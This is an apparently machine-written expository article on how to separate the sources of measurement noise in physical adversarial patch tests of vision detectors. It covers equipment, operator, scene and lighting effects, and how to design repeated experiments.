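# Variance decomposition of measurement noise in physical adversarial robustness tests

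## What a physical robustness test measures, and why repeated tests disagree

A physical adversarial robustness test puts an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a vision model err, in front of a camera and records how often or how badly the model errs. The patch may be printed, worn or projected. Researchers run these tests because an attack that works on an image file may fail when the pattern is printed and filmed through a lens in daylight. Repeated tests of the same patch give different results because the equipment, operator, scene and lighting are never exactly the same. In variance decomposition, researchers repeat the test according to a plan and work out how much of the variation comes from each source.

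Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, found that results varied even without an attack. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, they aimed a projector and a web camera at toy figurines and fed the pictures to a classifier, a model that assigns a whole picture to one of a fixed set of classes (here ten). In an early trial, one projected pixel, spread by distance into a larger spot of light, cut the classifier's probability for a toy car from 89% to 43%. But when they tried to make the demonstration repeatable, they saw that the classification of an unattacked toy varied a great deal with its distance and orientation. They changed the projected background from black to white, blocked stray reflections with foam and dimmed the projector with a grey filter. The baseline then looked much more stable to them, but they give no before-and-after figures, so the paper doesn't show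 how much of the variation the lighting had caused.

The toy airplane scored 1.000 in every picture without added light. Under plain white light from the projector, with the scene left untouched, its score averaged 0.151 over twenty pictures and ranged from 0.017 to 0.997. A single picture could therefore have shown white light either preventing recognition or having almost no effect. The toy cat never scored above 0.020 under the same light, so the amount of noise also differs between targets. The optimised light pattern lowered the airplane's average score to 0.133, only 0.018 below the average under plain white light. Single pictures under white light had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a result from the average) of 0.198.

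### From a pattern to a number

A laboratory might want to know whether a printed patch hides a person from a detector. A detector is a model that finds and labels objects in an image and gives each a confidence score.

The patch starts as a file, and the printer gets some of the colours wrong. Other laboratories use a screen or a projector, which introduces different errors. An operator then pins the patch to a jacket, shows the wearer where to stand, and puts the camera at the planned distance and height. Even careful operators will do this slightly differently from each other and from one day to the next. The scene consists of the target object, the background and the geometry, which includes distance and angle. Lamps or daylight illuminate the scene.

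A camera then photographs the scene. Nichols and Jasper point out that sensors add random noise, which depends on shutter speed and temperature. They also warn that a camera shifts its colour balance in response to the light in front of it, including the light of a projected attack. Here, "equipment" means the camera and its internal processing, together with the printer, screen or projector that produces the patch.

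The detector comes last. Given the same image twice, a detector with fixed weights returns the same score, apart from rounding differences on some hardware. It adds little noise itself, but a small change in the image can change its score a lot.

The test produces one score for each frame, or image, in the recording. The laboratory can summarise these scores as a score drop, which is the model's score without the patch minus its score with the patch in the same conditions. If the model gives a person a score of 0.90 without the patch and 0.35 with it, the score drop is 0.55. The laboratory can also report an attack success rate, the share of frames or runs in which the attack causes the intended error, but this requires a threshold. If a detection needs a score of at least 0.50, a patch that keeps the person's score at 0.49 in every frame has a success rate of 100%, while one that keeps it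 at 0.51 has a success rate of zero, even though their score drops differ by only 0.02.

What the laboratory repeats also matters. A setup is one combination of operator, camera, scene and lighting, arranged once. A run is one placement of one patch in one setup, together with its recording. All frames of a run share the same imperfections, such as a crease in the paper or a slightly crooked pin. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance between frames that is common to all frames of the same run. When it is high, a hundred frames from one run hold little more information than a handful.

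In these terms, the twenty airplane pictures are twenty frames of a single run. Nichols and Jasper kept the airplane figurine still because they could not put it back in exactly the same place. The spread of 0.198 therefore excludes any variation from picking the airplane up and setting it down again.

### The result as a sum

The usual model writes the result of one run, say its score drop, as a sum:

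$$\text{result} = \text{mean} + \text{patch} + \text{equipment} + \text{operator} + \text{scene} + \text{lighting} + \text{interactions} + \text{remainder}$$

The mean is the average over all the patches and conditions of interest, and each later term is a departure from it. The operator term, for example, is how much results shift when this particular person does the test. The laboratory wants to measure the patch term, which is how much stronger or weaker this patch is than the average one.

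A patch-by-condition interaction is the extent to which a change of conditions affects some patches more than others. For example, a spotlight may wash out a glossy patch but not a matte one. When a laboratory compares two patches under the same conditions, a shift that affects both equally cancels, but an interaction does not cancel and can reverse their ranking. The remainder is the variation that persists when every listed factor is held fixed, plus any interactions that the experiment cannot separate.

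Whether a term counts as noise depends on the question the test is meant to answer. A company that will install only one model of camera can treat the camera as a fixed factor, meaning that the levels tested are the only ones of interest. If the three cameras in the laboratory are a sample of all the cameras the detector might be used with, the camera is a random factor, and the spread between cameras belongs in the uncertainty.

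If the terms vary independently, their variances add. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Each term's contribution to the total variance is called a variance component. For example, suppose the lighting raises or lowers the score drop by 3 points (a point is 0.01) and the operator raises or lowers it by 4, with all four combinations equally likely.

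| Lighting | Operator | Total shift | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +4 | +7 | 49 |
| +3 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| −3 | +4 | +1 | 1 |
| −3 | −4 | −7 | 49 |

The squares average 25, which is 9 for the lighting plus 16 for the operator, so the standard deviation of the total is 5. Adding the separate standard deviations would give 7, which is too large because the two shifts partly cancel in half of the cases.

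This calculation relies on the operator and the light being independent. If one operator always tested in the bright afternoon and the other on dull mornings, only the rows with +7 and −7 would occur. The variance would be 49, and no analysis could divide it between the operators and the light.

Squaring also makes the largest source dominate. In the example, lighting makes up 36% of the variance, but removing it only lowers the standard deviation from 5 to 4. Removing the operator's share instead lowers it to 3.

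Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, works through a fuller case, also invented, in which several raters mark essays that people write in response to several prompts. The variance components come out as follows:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 |
| Prompt | 0.06 |
| Rater | 0.02 |
| Person by prompt | 0.15 |
| Person by rater | 0.04 |
| Prompt by rater | 0.00 |
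| Remainder | 0.12 |

The seven variance components total 0.64, which gives a standard deviation of 0.80, whereas the seven separate standard deviations would add up to 1.82. If the persons were patches, the prompts scenes and the raters operators, differences between patches would account for only 39% of the variance in single results. The largest source of noise would be changes in how the patches rank from one scene to the next. Under Brennan's rule, averaging over two operators in the same scene would halve every component that involves the operator, including the residual, and lower the noise variance from 0.39 to 0.30. Using one operator in two scenes would lower it further, to 0.225.

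### Noise, bias and two kinds of agreement

Every term in the sum so far is noise. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the International Vocabulary of Metrology, defines random error as the component of measurement error that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". JCGM uses "bias" for an estimate of the systematic error, the part that repetition does not remove. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), or ISO 5725-1, makes the same distinction using "trueness" for the closeness of the average of many results to a true or accepted reference value, and "precision" for the closeness of the results to one another under stated conditions.

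*Projecting Trouble* contains an example of bias. Before recording anything, Nichols and Jasper moved each figurine around until the classifier gave it the highest baseline score they could get. Their baseline therefore describes a favourable pose, and taking more pictures of that pose would not bring the estimate closer to the score of a typical one. This could make the attack look stronger, because a high baseline leaves more room to fall, or weaker, because a pose that the model classifies easily may also resist the light better. Variance decomposition cannot reveal this bias because every run shares it.

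Trueness is also hard to assess because the strength of a patch has no obvious reference value. The closest substitute is an average over a range of conditions, and the tester has to specify that range.

ISO treats repeatability and reproducibility as the two extremes of precision, with the least and the most variability respectively, and allows for intermediate cases. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats made over a short time. Under its reproducibility condition, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. For a patch test, repeatability is the agreement between runs made under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the agreement between runs made with a different operator, equipment, place or time. In the sum above, repeated runs of one patch under repeatability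 conditions differ only by the remainder. When all the conditions change, the differences also include the equipment, operator, scene and lighting terms and their interactions.

A test repeated with a different operator but the same camera falls between the extremes, so calling a result "reproducible" conveys very little on its own. JCGM asks for a statement of which conditions changed and which did not.

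The standards body ASTM (2017), in its guide to measurement systems, also calls repeatability "equipment variation" and reproducibility "appraiser variation". These terms are likely to confuse readers with a manufacturing background, because equipment variation is the scatter that one operator gets with one instrument, while variation from a change of camera counts here as reproducibility.

### Where the method comes from

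Variance decomposition of measurement noise comes partly from manufacturing. In a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, several operators measure the same parts several times, and the analysis separates real differences between parts from differences between operators and from scatter in repeated measurements. NIST's *Gauge R & R studies*, part of the US standards institute's online statistics handbook, lists the parts, operators and gauges as the design choices and covers bias under a separate heading. Such studies are often small. The worked examples in BSI's *Selected illustrations of gauge repeatability and reproducibility studies* have two main sources of variation and a continuous measurement, and do not cover pass/fail results. Robustness tests that record success or failure for each frame produce pass/fail results, which need separate treatment.

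The other root is in psychology and education, where classical test theory split a score into a true score and a single random error term. Generalizability theory uses analysis of variance to divide that error into separate components. According to Brennan and Liao's *G Theory References* (2022), most researchers date the theory to a 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. Brennan writes in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory* that the essentials were largely complete in technical reports from 1960 and 1961, and also credits earlier work by the statistician Ronald Fisher and others. For patch testing, the theory's main attractions are that it handles interactions explicitly and uses the estimated components to design the next measurement.

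Both ideas already appear in machine learning work outside adversarial testing. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), Chen, Lu and Simonetti, statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommend measuring the same patient repeatedly, with the same or a different operator and device, followed by a variance component analysis of the model's continuous score. They note that such a study is inexpensive partly because it does not require knowing the correct diagnosis. *Estimating the repeatability and reproducibility of an AI-embedded measuring device* (2025) adapts ISO 5725 to on-board cameras that detect road markings.

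### What papers on physical attacks report

Adversarial testing has mostly not followed. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) complain that physical evaluations are often qualitative, or report a success rate over video frames that does not allow a fair comparison between patches. Their own protocol is much stricter. They place life-size cardboard cutouts of celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and show the patches on a screen, so that every patch appears in the same place, at the same size and angle. For each patch, they average the highest detection score from each frame and compare the result with the averages for a blank screen and for random noise, at distances from 2 to 9 metres and over a range of angles.

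This is a sensible way to rank patches in one laboratory, but it removes variation instead of measuring it. The averages don't show how much a result would change with paper, another camera or another operator. Even under this much control, the scores showed large spikes at some distances, which Bagley and colleagues take as a sign of other influences such as losses in imaging and ambient light. They describe no repeat runs at a given distance, so a spike could be an effect of the distance or something particular to one recording.

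Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, argue that a patch that succeeds from one well-chosen view may pose little practical risk. Each real photograph captures only one pose, distance, illumination and background, and repeating the test densely with a real camera takes a lot of labour. They therefore reconstruct a real scene in three dimensions from photographs, insert the patch, and render it from many positions to map where the attack works. Against matched photographs from seven real scenes, they report 99.30% agreement in success rates, compared with 93.54% for the common shortcut of warping the patch and pasting it into a flat image. The map covers viewpoint, distance and surroundings far more thoroughly than manual photography could, but it does not capture variation introduced by the photographer or the printer.

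Judging from these two papers, researchers usually report a percentage of frames in a few conditions they chose, without estimating how much that percentage would change if someone repeated the whole setup. Two papers are limited evidence about a field, although the complaint by Bagley and colleagues also covers several earlier papers. A limited literature search found no published physical adversarial test that separates the effects of equipment, operator, scene and lighting within one experiment, but one may exist.

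## Where the variation comes from: equipment, operator, scene and lighting

The evidence on each of the four sources comes from separate studies, and most of the researchers wanted to show that an attack works, not to measure noise. A few repeated a measurement without deliberately changing anything, and the scatter of such repeats estimates a variance component directly. Far more often, researchers changed one condition, such as the distance, and compared the results. This tells a tester how sensitive the result is to distance. How much noise distance adds also depends on how far it drifts when someone sets up the test again. For small drifts,

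$$\text{variance added} \approx (\text{change in result per unit of the condition})^2 \times (\text{variance of the condition between repeats})$$

Suppose a score drop shrinks by 0.4 points for each extra centimetre between camera and patch. An operator who sets the distance with a tape measure, to within a standard deviation of 2 cm, adds a standard deviation of 0.8 points to the results. An operator who paces it out, with a standard deviation of 20 cm, adds a standard deviation of 8 points, which is a hundred times the variance. Most of the studies below report how sensitive the score is to a factor, but not how much that factor drifts.

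Many of them also attacked detectors released between 2015 and 2020. Success rates against those detectors are a poor guide to current models, but lenses, paper and people still introduce errors in the same ways.

### Equipment

In most cameras, the sensor measures light through a grid of red, green and blue filters, so each pixel records only one colour. The camera's image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, suppresses noise, corrects the colour balance and adjusts the tones. Manufacturers tune these steps differently, so two cameras pointed at the same patch give the detector different pictures. Sensor noise also makes pictures from the same camera differ slightly from one another.

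Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much pictures from the same camera vary. They photographed an unchanged laboratory scene four times with each of three cameras, at 30-second intervals, and compared each photograph with the one before.

| Camera | Pixels that changed | Largest change, on a scale of 0 to 255 |
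|---|---|---|
| ZED2i stereo camera | 89.2–89.7% | 45–87 |
| iPhone 16 | 68.3–79.2% | 33–78 |
| YI dash camera | 71.4–71.9% | 88–125 |

An average of 78.26% of pixels changed across all nine comparisons. These are true repeats, which are unusual in this literature. Biton and colleagues attribute the changes to environmental factors, but the lamps and the sensor could both have varied between photographs, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

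The 78% includes pixels that changed by a single level, so it makes the variation sound worse than it is. If sensor noise had a standard deviation of only half a level, independently in each of a pixel's three colour values, about 49% of the values would stay the same from one photograph to the next after rounding to whole levels. All three values would stay the same in only about 12% of pixels, so nearly 90% of pixels would change with no visible difference. The last column shows that the real changes were clearly larger in places.

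A detector also combines many pixels. Averaging independent errors over *n* pixels divides their standard deviation by √*n*, so noise of 3 levels shrinks to 0.03 over an area of 100 by 100 pixels. An adversarial pattern works because its pixels push the model in a coordinated way, which random noise doesn't do.

The effect of the remaining noise depends on the starting score. Many detectors calculate the score from an internal value *z* with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in between. If noise moves *z* by up to 0.5 in either direction, a score that starts at *z* = 5 stays between 0.989 and 0.996, while one that starts at *z* = 0 can range from 0.38 to 0.62. Nichols and Jasper's toy airplane followed this pattern, with steady scores until they added white light. A patch that half works should therefore give noisier scores than a bare object or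 a patch that works completely. Biton and colleagues compared only the pixels of their repeated photographs, so their experiment doesn't show how much variance the camera adds to a score drop.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared cameras in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*. They used two cameras and four phones to photograph a person carrying a patch next to a second person without one. For each patch and device, they took five images in each of four sessions and counted how often the detector YOLOv5 missed the person with the patch. The attack success rates, in percent, cover two patches from earlier work (AdvPatch and T-SEA) and two versions of their own.

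| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPatch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Own patch, designed without a simulated camera | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| Own patch, full method | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

Wei, Wang and colleagues conclude that AdvPatch fluctuates significantly between cameras and that their full method removes this fluctuation. They also find that detection of the unpatched person stays relatively stable, as expected for a score near its ceiling.

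However, each percentage comes from only twenty images. If AdvPatch had the same 17.5% chance of success with every camera, and the images were independent, the six rates would still have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. The observed standard deviation is 11.7 points, and a spread at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. For the patch designed without a simulated camera, the same calculation gives 10.2 points, and the observed value is 11.0. The full method clearly raised the average success rate, from 70.0% to 95.8%, but the photographs provide little evidence that it made the attack less dependent on the camera.

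The twenty images aren't fully independent either. AdvPatch's 20% with the Sony camera is four of the twenty images, and all four could have come from the same session. Wei, Wang and colleagues pooled the sessions in their results. A breakdown by session would have shown how much the rates varied between sessions with the same camera and patch.

Their simulation is stronger evidence that camera processing matters. They pasted the patches into existing photographs containing 855 people and passed the same pictures through four simulated settings of the image signal processor. AdvPatch's success rate varied from 22.9% to 38.3% across the settings, and the full method's from 57.4% to 73.8%. The effect of the setting also depended on the patch, a patch-by-condition interaction. Going from the first setting to the second lowered AdvPatch's rate from 38.3% to 30.4% but raised the full method's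 from 64.5% to 73.8%. An attacker can exploit such differences, and *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) tuned attacks to individual camera types. But the four settings are not a sample of cameras on the market, so the simulation doesn't show how much results would differ between two ordinary phones.

Resolution can matter more than compression. Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, filmed a shirt covered in a repeating adversarial pattern, which hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of frames. Compressing the same frames heavily, to a JPEG quality of 25%, lowered the success rate to 74%. Halving their width and height instead lowered it to 79%, and reducing both to a quarter lowered it to 7%. Every test used the same footage, so variation between runs cannot explain the difference. A laboratory that changes cameras, or lets its software shrink images without documenting it, could therefore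 measure a very low success rate for a strong attack.

Printing introduces errors before the camera adds its own. Biton and colleagues compared three digital patches with printed copies, which were made on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and photographed with the same three cameras. On average, 99.34% of pixels differed. Since about 78% of pixels differ between two photographs of an unchanged scene, the size of the changes is more informative than their number. The largest change in a pixel averaged 221 levels, compared with 75 for the repeated photographs.

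These colour errors went with a large loss of attack strength. Across two detectors and five objects, the average score was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted in digitally and 0.90 with the patch printed, so printing reduced the average drop from 0.31 to 0.07. The loss varied by object. For YOLOv3, a cup scored 0.97 without a patch, 0.24 with the digital patch and 0.58 with the printed one. A potted plant scored 0.81, 0.25 and 0.87, so it was slightly easier to detect with the printed patch than with none.

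The measured differences also depended on the camera. Judged by the total size of the pixel changes, the third patch was the most faithfully printed of the three when seen through the stereo camera or the dash camera, but the least faithful through the iPhone. This could be an interaction between patch and camera or the noise of a single photograph, which cannot be distinguished without repeats of each combination.

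Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured a single printer's colour errors by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it and comparing each printed colour with the one requested. The median error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid. One chart on one printer gives a bias shared by every patch from that printer. Estimating a variance component would require printing the same patch several times or on several printers, which neither team reports doing.

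Limiting the set of inks can either raise or lower a design's success rate. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues designed decals for the tops of vehicles, some restricted to the measured colours and some to an idealised set. The restricted designs succeeded more often against SegFormer-B0, a model that labels every pixel of an image (14.7% versus 10.6%), but less often against CLIPSeg, another such model (43.4% versus 55.3%). Each percentage is an average over three designs that differ only in the random start of the optimisation, and the three restricted designs ranged from 12.7% to 17.2% against SegFormer-B0. A claim about a method of making patches, rather than about one patch, therefore also has to include this variation between designs.

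### Operator

Some operator errors, such as errors in placing a pin, vary from run to run. Others, such as misreading an instruction, stay the same for a whole session, so they are noticed only when someone else repeats the test or checks it against an independent measurement.

Shrestha and colleagues had a persistent error in their measurements. They photographed printed decals on die-cast model vehicles inside a frame of printed markers, which software was supposed to use to calculate the camera's position. Someone had reassembled the frame incorrectly, and its width-to-height ratio measured 0.55 instead of 1.00 at every distance. Repeated photographs gave consistent results, so the mistake was visible only in a comparison with the known geometry. The team recovered the distances from the known length of the vehicles instead.

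Cutting and placing errors matter most when the attack depends on shape and position. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed white patches of insulating material whose outline hides a pedestrian from both ordinary and infrared cameras simultaneously. The operator cuts out the shape with scissors and attaches it with velcro. To see how precise this has to be, the researchers simulated errors on 120 image pairs, with YOLOv3 as the detector.

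| Simulated error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.33% |
| Patch shifted by 3 pixels | 64.17% |
| Patch shifted by 5 pixels | 55.00% |
| Patch 5% incomplete | 68.33% |
| Patch 10% incomplete | 60.83% |

(The paper prints 68.83% for the fourth case, but its stated drop of 5.00 points gives 68.33%.) If one operator is typically off by 3 pixels and another by 5, their results will differ by about 9 points. Since the optimised position is already favourable, a shift in almost any direction is likely to weaken the attack. A careless operator therefore gets a lower average as well as more scatter, and extra runs by the same person won't correct the lower average. The simulation gives only the sensitivity to these shifts, and a tester would also need to know how large real operators' errors are to calculate a variance component. Wei, Huang and colleagues did not measure those errors.

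Another experiment by Niederhut produced the most dramatic failure to reproduce a result. He took screenshots of adversarial patches from three published papers on clothing attacks, had a vendor print them on shirts, and filmed one wearer on a residential pavement from 2 metres away, for about six seconds per shirt. All three attacks had a success rate of 0% against each of three detectors. The original researchers had reported success rates of about 63% for one attack and 50% for another in physical tests against YOLOv2. The third had been tested only in simulation. Niederhut's own pattern reached 89% under nearly the same procedure, so the procedure could detect a successful attack.

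A fall from 63% to 0% would far exceed the variation from any other source discussed here, but the operator was only one of many things that changed. The wearer, printer, camera, location and season were all different, and the T-shirt patch appeared smaller than the original. Niederhut suspects the original researchers may have published reduced versions of their patches, which would fit his finding about resolution. The operator could therefore account for almost none of the difference or most of it.

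A report can easily omit this kind of variation, as his error bars do. The average score with the printed T-shirt patch was 0.75 ± 0.01 for YOLOv2, compared with 0.83 ± 0.01 for a control shirt. The interval comes from about 200 frames of one short video. It shows how precisely he knows the average for that video, not how much the score would change if the wearer took the shirt off and put it on again.

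*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 1,011 photographs of printed patches that make detectors see objects that aren't there. Twenty volunteers each received three of the 60 patches at random and photographed them with phones in at least five public places. Each patch went to only one volunteer, so if a patch did badly, the patch may have been weak or the volunteer may have stood too far away.

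Each volunteer had three randomly assigned patches, so an analyst who knew who took each photograph could compare the differences between volunteers with the differences between patches photographed by the same volunteer. The volunteer component would still include the effects of the phone, the places and the weather. The estimate would also be rough, because the patches came in two shapes and targeted ten kinds of object and three detectors. Braunegg and colleagues do not report such an analysis.

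The volunteers' photographs show how much depends on the operator. In 947 of the 1,011 images, the patch takes up less than 10% of the picture because the volunteers chose to stand that far back. In about a quarter, the card is bent. Judging the photographs was also partly subjective. Three annotators classified the patch in each image as facing the camera, angled or severely angled, and all three agreed on only about 70% of images.

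None of these four studies had several operators test the same patches under the same conditions, so they offer no estimate of the operator's variance component for a laboratory to use.

### Scene

Distance changes the number of pixels that a patch occupies. The width of an object in the image, in pixels, is

$$\text{width in pixels} = \frac{\text{focal length in pixels} \times \text{real width}}{\text{distance}}$$

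The simulated aerial camera of Shrestha and colleagues has a focal length of about 711 pixels, so a decal 2 metres wide spans 71 pixels from a height of 20 metres and 24 pixels from 60 metres. Any detail finer than a pixel blurs into its surroundings. Viewing the decal at an angle compresses it further in one direction.

The attack succeeded less often as the camera moved higher or tilted further from vertical. Against SegFormer-B0, with the camera pointing almost straight down, the success rate was 69.1% from heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18.2% from 30 to 40 metres, 6.7% from 40 to 50 metres and 3.6% above 50 metres. Across all heights, the rate fell from 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

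These are differences between chosen conditions, but they give the sensitivity needed for the formula at the start of this section. Between the midpoints of the two lowest height ranges, the success rate falls by about 5 points per metre. If the height varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 1 metre, it would add a standard deviation of about 5 points. Between the two highest ranges, the rate falls by only 0.3 points per metre, so the same variation in height would add almost nothing. The slopes are rough because each range contains only 55 to 68 usable views of three vehicles. Still, a variance component that a laboratory measures at one distance may be badly wrong at another.

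Wei, Huang and colleagues filmed a real person wearing their patches. The success rate was 73.5% from the front at 4 metres, 67.0% at an angle of 15 degrees and 46.5% at 30 degrees. It was 71.0% at 6 metres and 61.5% when the person sat down. They describe one 20-second recording, or about 200 frames, per scenario. The 27-point drop at 30 degrees is probably real, but two recordings at the same distance could easily differ by the 2.5 points that separate 4 and 6 metres, and there are no repeat recordings to check this. The spikes in Bagley and colleagues' distance curves are ambiguous for the same reason.

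An attack's effect can weaken or strengthen with distance. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) say in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* that patterns for hiding pedestrians commonly perform poorly at medium and long range, partly because distant patterns look different in reality than in simulation. But in an 81-run experiment with projected patches and a toy car, which a later section re-analyses, Biton and colleagues found a stronger effect at 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. Distance also makes the bare object harder to recognise, and the score drop depends on both effects. A tester therefore can't simply borrow a distance correction from another study.

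Small changes in viewpoint may matter too. Biton and colleagues used a stereo camera with two lenses side by side. A projected patch lowered the toy car's score to 0.16 with a single lens, but the score was 0.59 when they took the higher of the two lenses' scores. These figures may come from different patches, because the team optimised each patch through the camera. A potted plant with a printed patch scored 0.86 with one lens and 0.99 with the higher of two, and this comparison avoids the problem if they used the same sticker in both tests.

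The target object is part of the scene. Biton and colleagues projected patches onto six ceramic cups that differed only in colour, with the camera, distance and room light held constant. The patches reduced the detector's score by 100% on the white, light grey and yellow cups, 78% on the green one, 46% on the orange one and 45% on the blue one. They ran the attack three times for each colour but report only the averages, which don't show how repeatable it was. The spread between runs would also have included differences between patches, because each run optimised a new one.

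The printed test by Shrestha and colleagues is the best source here for measurements of how results vary between setups. They photographed each scene with and without the decal, seconds apart from the same position, so that the light and the camera's automatic exposure were nearly identical within a pair. They had 21 pairs from seven positions in the range of heights they wanted to compare with their simulation. The decal never made the detector miss a vehicle. It lowered the detector's score by 0.024 on average, but almost all of this came from one position, where the average drop was 0.150. The average drops at the other six ranged from −0.0002 to 0.0113. A team that photographed only one position could therefore have reported either a modest effect or none, depending on which position it chose. Shrestha and colleagues photographed the unusual position in only one session, so what made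 it different is unknown.

The upper limit on the success rate calculated from the same data depends on what counts as a repeat. From zero successes in 21 pairs, Shrestha and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most 13.3%, assuming the pairs are independent. If pairs from the same position always succeed or fail together, the test has only seven independent results, and the limit rises to about 35%.

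Yuan and Zhang's rendered maps can show sensitivity to viewpoint but not how much repeated photographs vary, because a renderer without added noise produces the same image each time it renders the same view.

### Lighting

Light affects both the average result and the noise around it. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%. In a quarter of the light, with the same exposure, it collects 2,500 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, or 2%. Most cameras compensate for dim light by lengthening the exposure, which blurs movement, or by amplifying the signal, which also amplifies the noise. They also adjust the colour balance, so a change of lamp can alter the colours of a patch in ways that depend on the camera. Some lamps flicker faster than people can see, and with short exposures this makes some frames brighter than others.

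Room light affects printed and projected patches differently. A printed patch reflects the light in the room, so a brighter lamp brightens the patch and its surroundings by about the same factor. A projector adds its own light. If it adds 300 lux (a measure of illumination) to the bright parts of a pattern in a room with 100 lux, those parts receive four times as much light as the dark parts. In a room with 300 lux, they receive only twice as much. Projected patches should therefore weaken as the room gets brighter. In the 81-run experiment, Biton and colleagues found no clear trend between 100 and 400 lux, though noise in the data could have hidden an effect.

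In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 was 17.4% in the morning, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening. They suggest that viewing geometry matters more than illumination over the range they sampled. That range covered heights from about 20 to 60 metres but only three fixed times of day, all in clear weather. If they had included rain and street lamps and fixed the height to within a metre, illumination might have mattered more than geometry. A source's contribution always depends on how widely it varies in the conditions the test is supposed to represent.

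Outdoor tests usually change something else along with the light. Wei, Huang and colleagues measured a success rate of 73.5% indoors and 57.0% outdoors, but the background changed too. Niederhut points out that the season, and with it the outdoor light, had changed by the time he filmed the three attacks that failed. He reports the same YOLOv2 score for the control shirt, 0.83, as in his first experiment, so he apparently did not film it again in the new light. If so, his comparison between the published attacks and the control includes a change of season. A new six-second video of the control shirt would have shown how much that mattered.

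## Planning repeated tests so that the sources can be separated

A plan for repeated tests starts with the claim the laboratory wants to make. Supporting the claim "this patch lowers the score by 36 points on our doorbell camera under the porch light" takes a much smaller experiment than supporting "this patch lowers the score by 36 points", because the second claim also covers cameras and lighting that the laboratory has never tried.

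After writing down the claim, the laboratory decides how to treat each source of variation. It can hold the source constant, treat it as a fixed factor by testing several chosen conditions and reporting on each, or treat it as a random factor by drawing conditions from the population the claim covers.

### The camera as part of the system or as noise

Suppose a laboratory tests a patch with three cameras and finds score drops of 30, 36 and 42 points, each from so many runs that the remaining noise is negligible.

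| Claim | Role of the camera | Score drop | Uncertainty from the choice of cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product, which uses the second camera | Held constant | 36 | None |
| Three products, one with each camera | Fixed factor | 30, 36 and 42 | None |
| Cameras in general | Random factor | 36 on average | 3.5 points |

The 3.5 points are the standard deviation between cameras, 6 points, divided by √3. The company with one product has no need to test other cameras, because its camera is part of the system. For the general claim, only testing more cameras would reduce the 3.5 points, even if the same three were run a thousand more times. The cameras also have to resemble a random sample. Three chosen because they were at hand may all come from one manufacturer, so it is better to list the models in use and draw at random from the list.

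ISO's guidance on precision under intermediate conditions treats factors as random effects, and allows a fixed effect only after a study to optimise the method or its calibration. This makes sense for operators, whose individual habits should not influence the result, but less so for lighting, because a customer may specifically want to know what happens at night.

Some sources need to be split into separate factors. A scene, for example, includes both a distance and a background, and a laboratory might fix the distances at 2, 5 and 10 metres but choose the backgrounds at random.

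Holding a source of variation constant makes comparisons cleaner, but the results then apply to fewer conditions. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, tested printed patches against a detector with a green vase in view, and set the camera's white balance, exposure and focus by hand. Most cameras in use adjust these settings automatically, so the results leave out a source of variation that those cameras would introduce.

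### Crossed, nested and split-plot designs

Two factors are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other. In an example gauge study from Minitab, a maker of statistical software, three operators each measure the same ten parts three times. If three operators each test with all three cameras, the comparison between operators is fair because they all used the same cameras. Repeated runs of the nine operator-camera pairs also show whether one operator has trouble with a particular camera.

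If each operator uses only their own camera, the effects of operator and camera are confounded. When the third operator's results are 12 points higher than the first's, the cause could be the person, the camera or both. More runs of the same three pairs won't help separate the two effects, but having the operators swap cameras for a day would.

One factor is nested within another when each of its levels belongs to only one level of the other. NIST's *How can I account for nested variation (restricted randomization)?* uses the example of measurement sites on silicon wafers, where site 1 on one wafer is a different physical spot from site 1 on the next. Prints are nested within patches in the same way, because the first print of patch A and the first print of patch B share only a number. A laboratory that prints each patch three times can estimate the variance from printing by comparing prints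 of the same patch.

Cameras can also be nested within operators, for example if each operator has two cameras that nobody else uses. Differences between operators don't affect the difference between one operator's two cameras, so the laboratory can estimate both variance components. However, it can't tell whether a camera would behave differently with another operator, and any such interaction becomes part of the camera's variance component.

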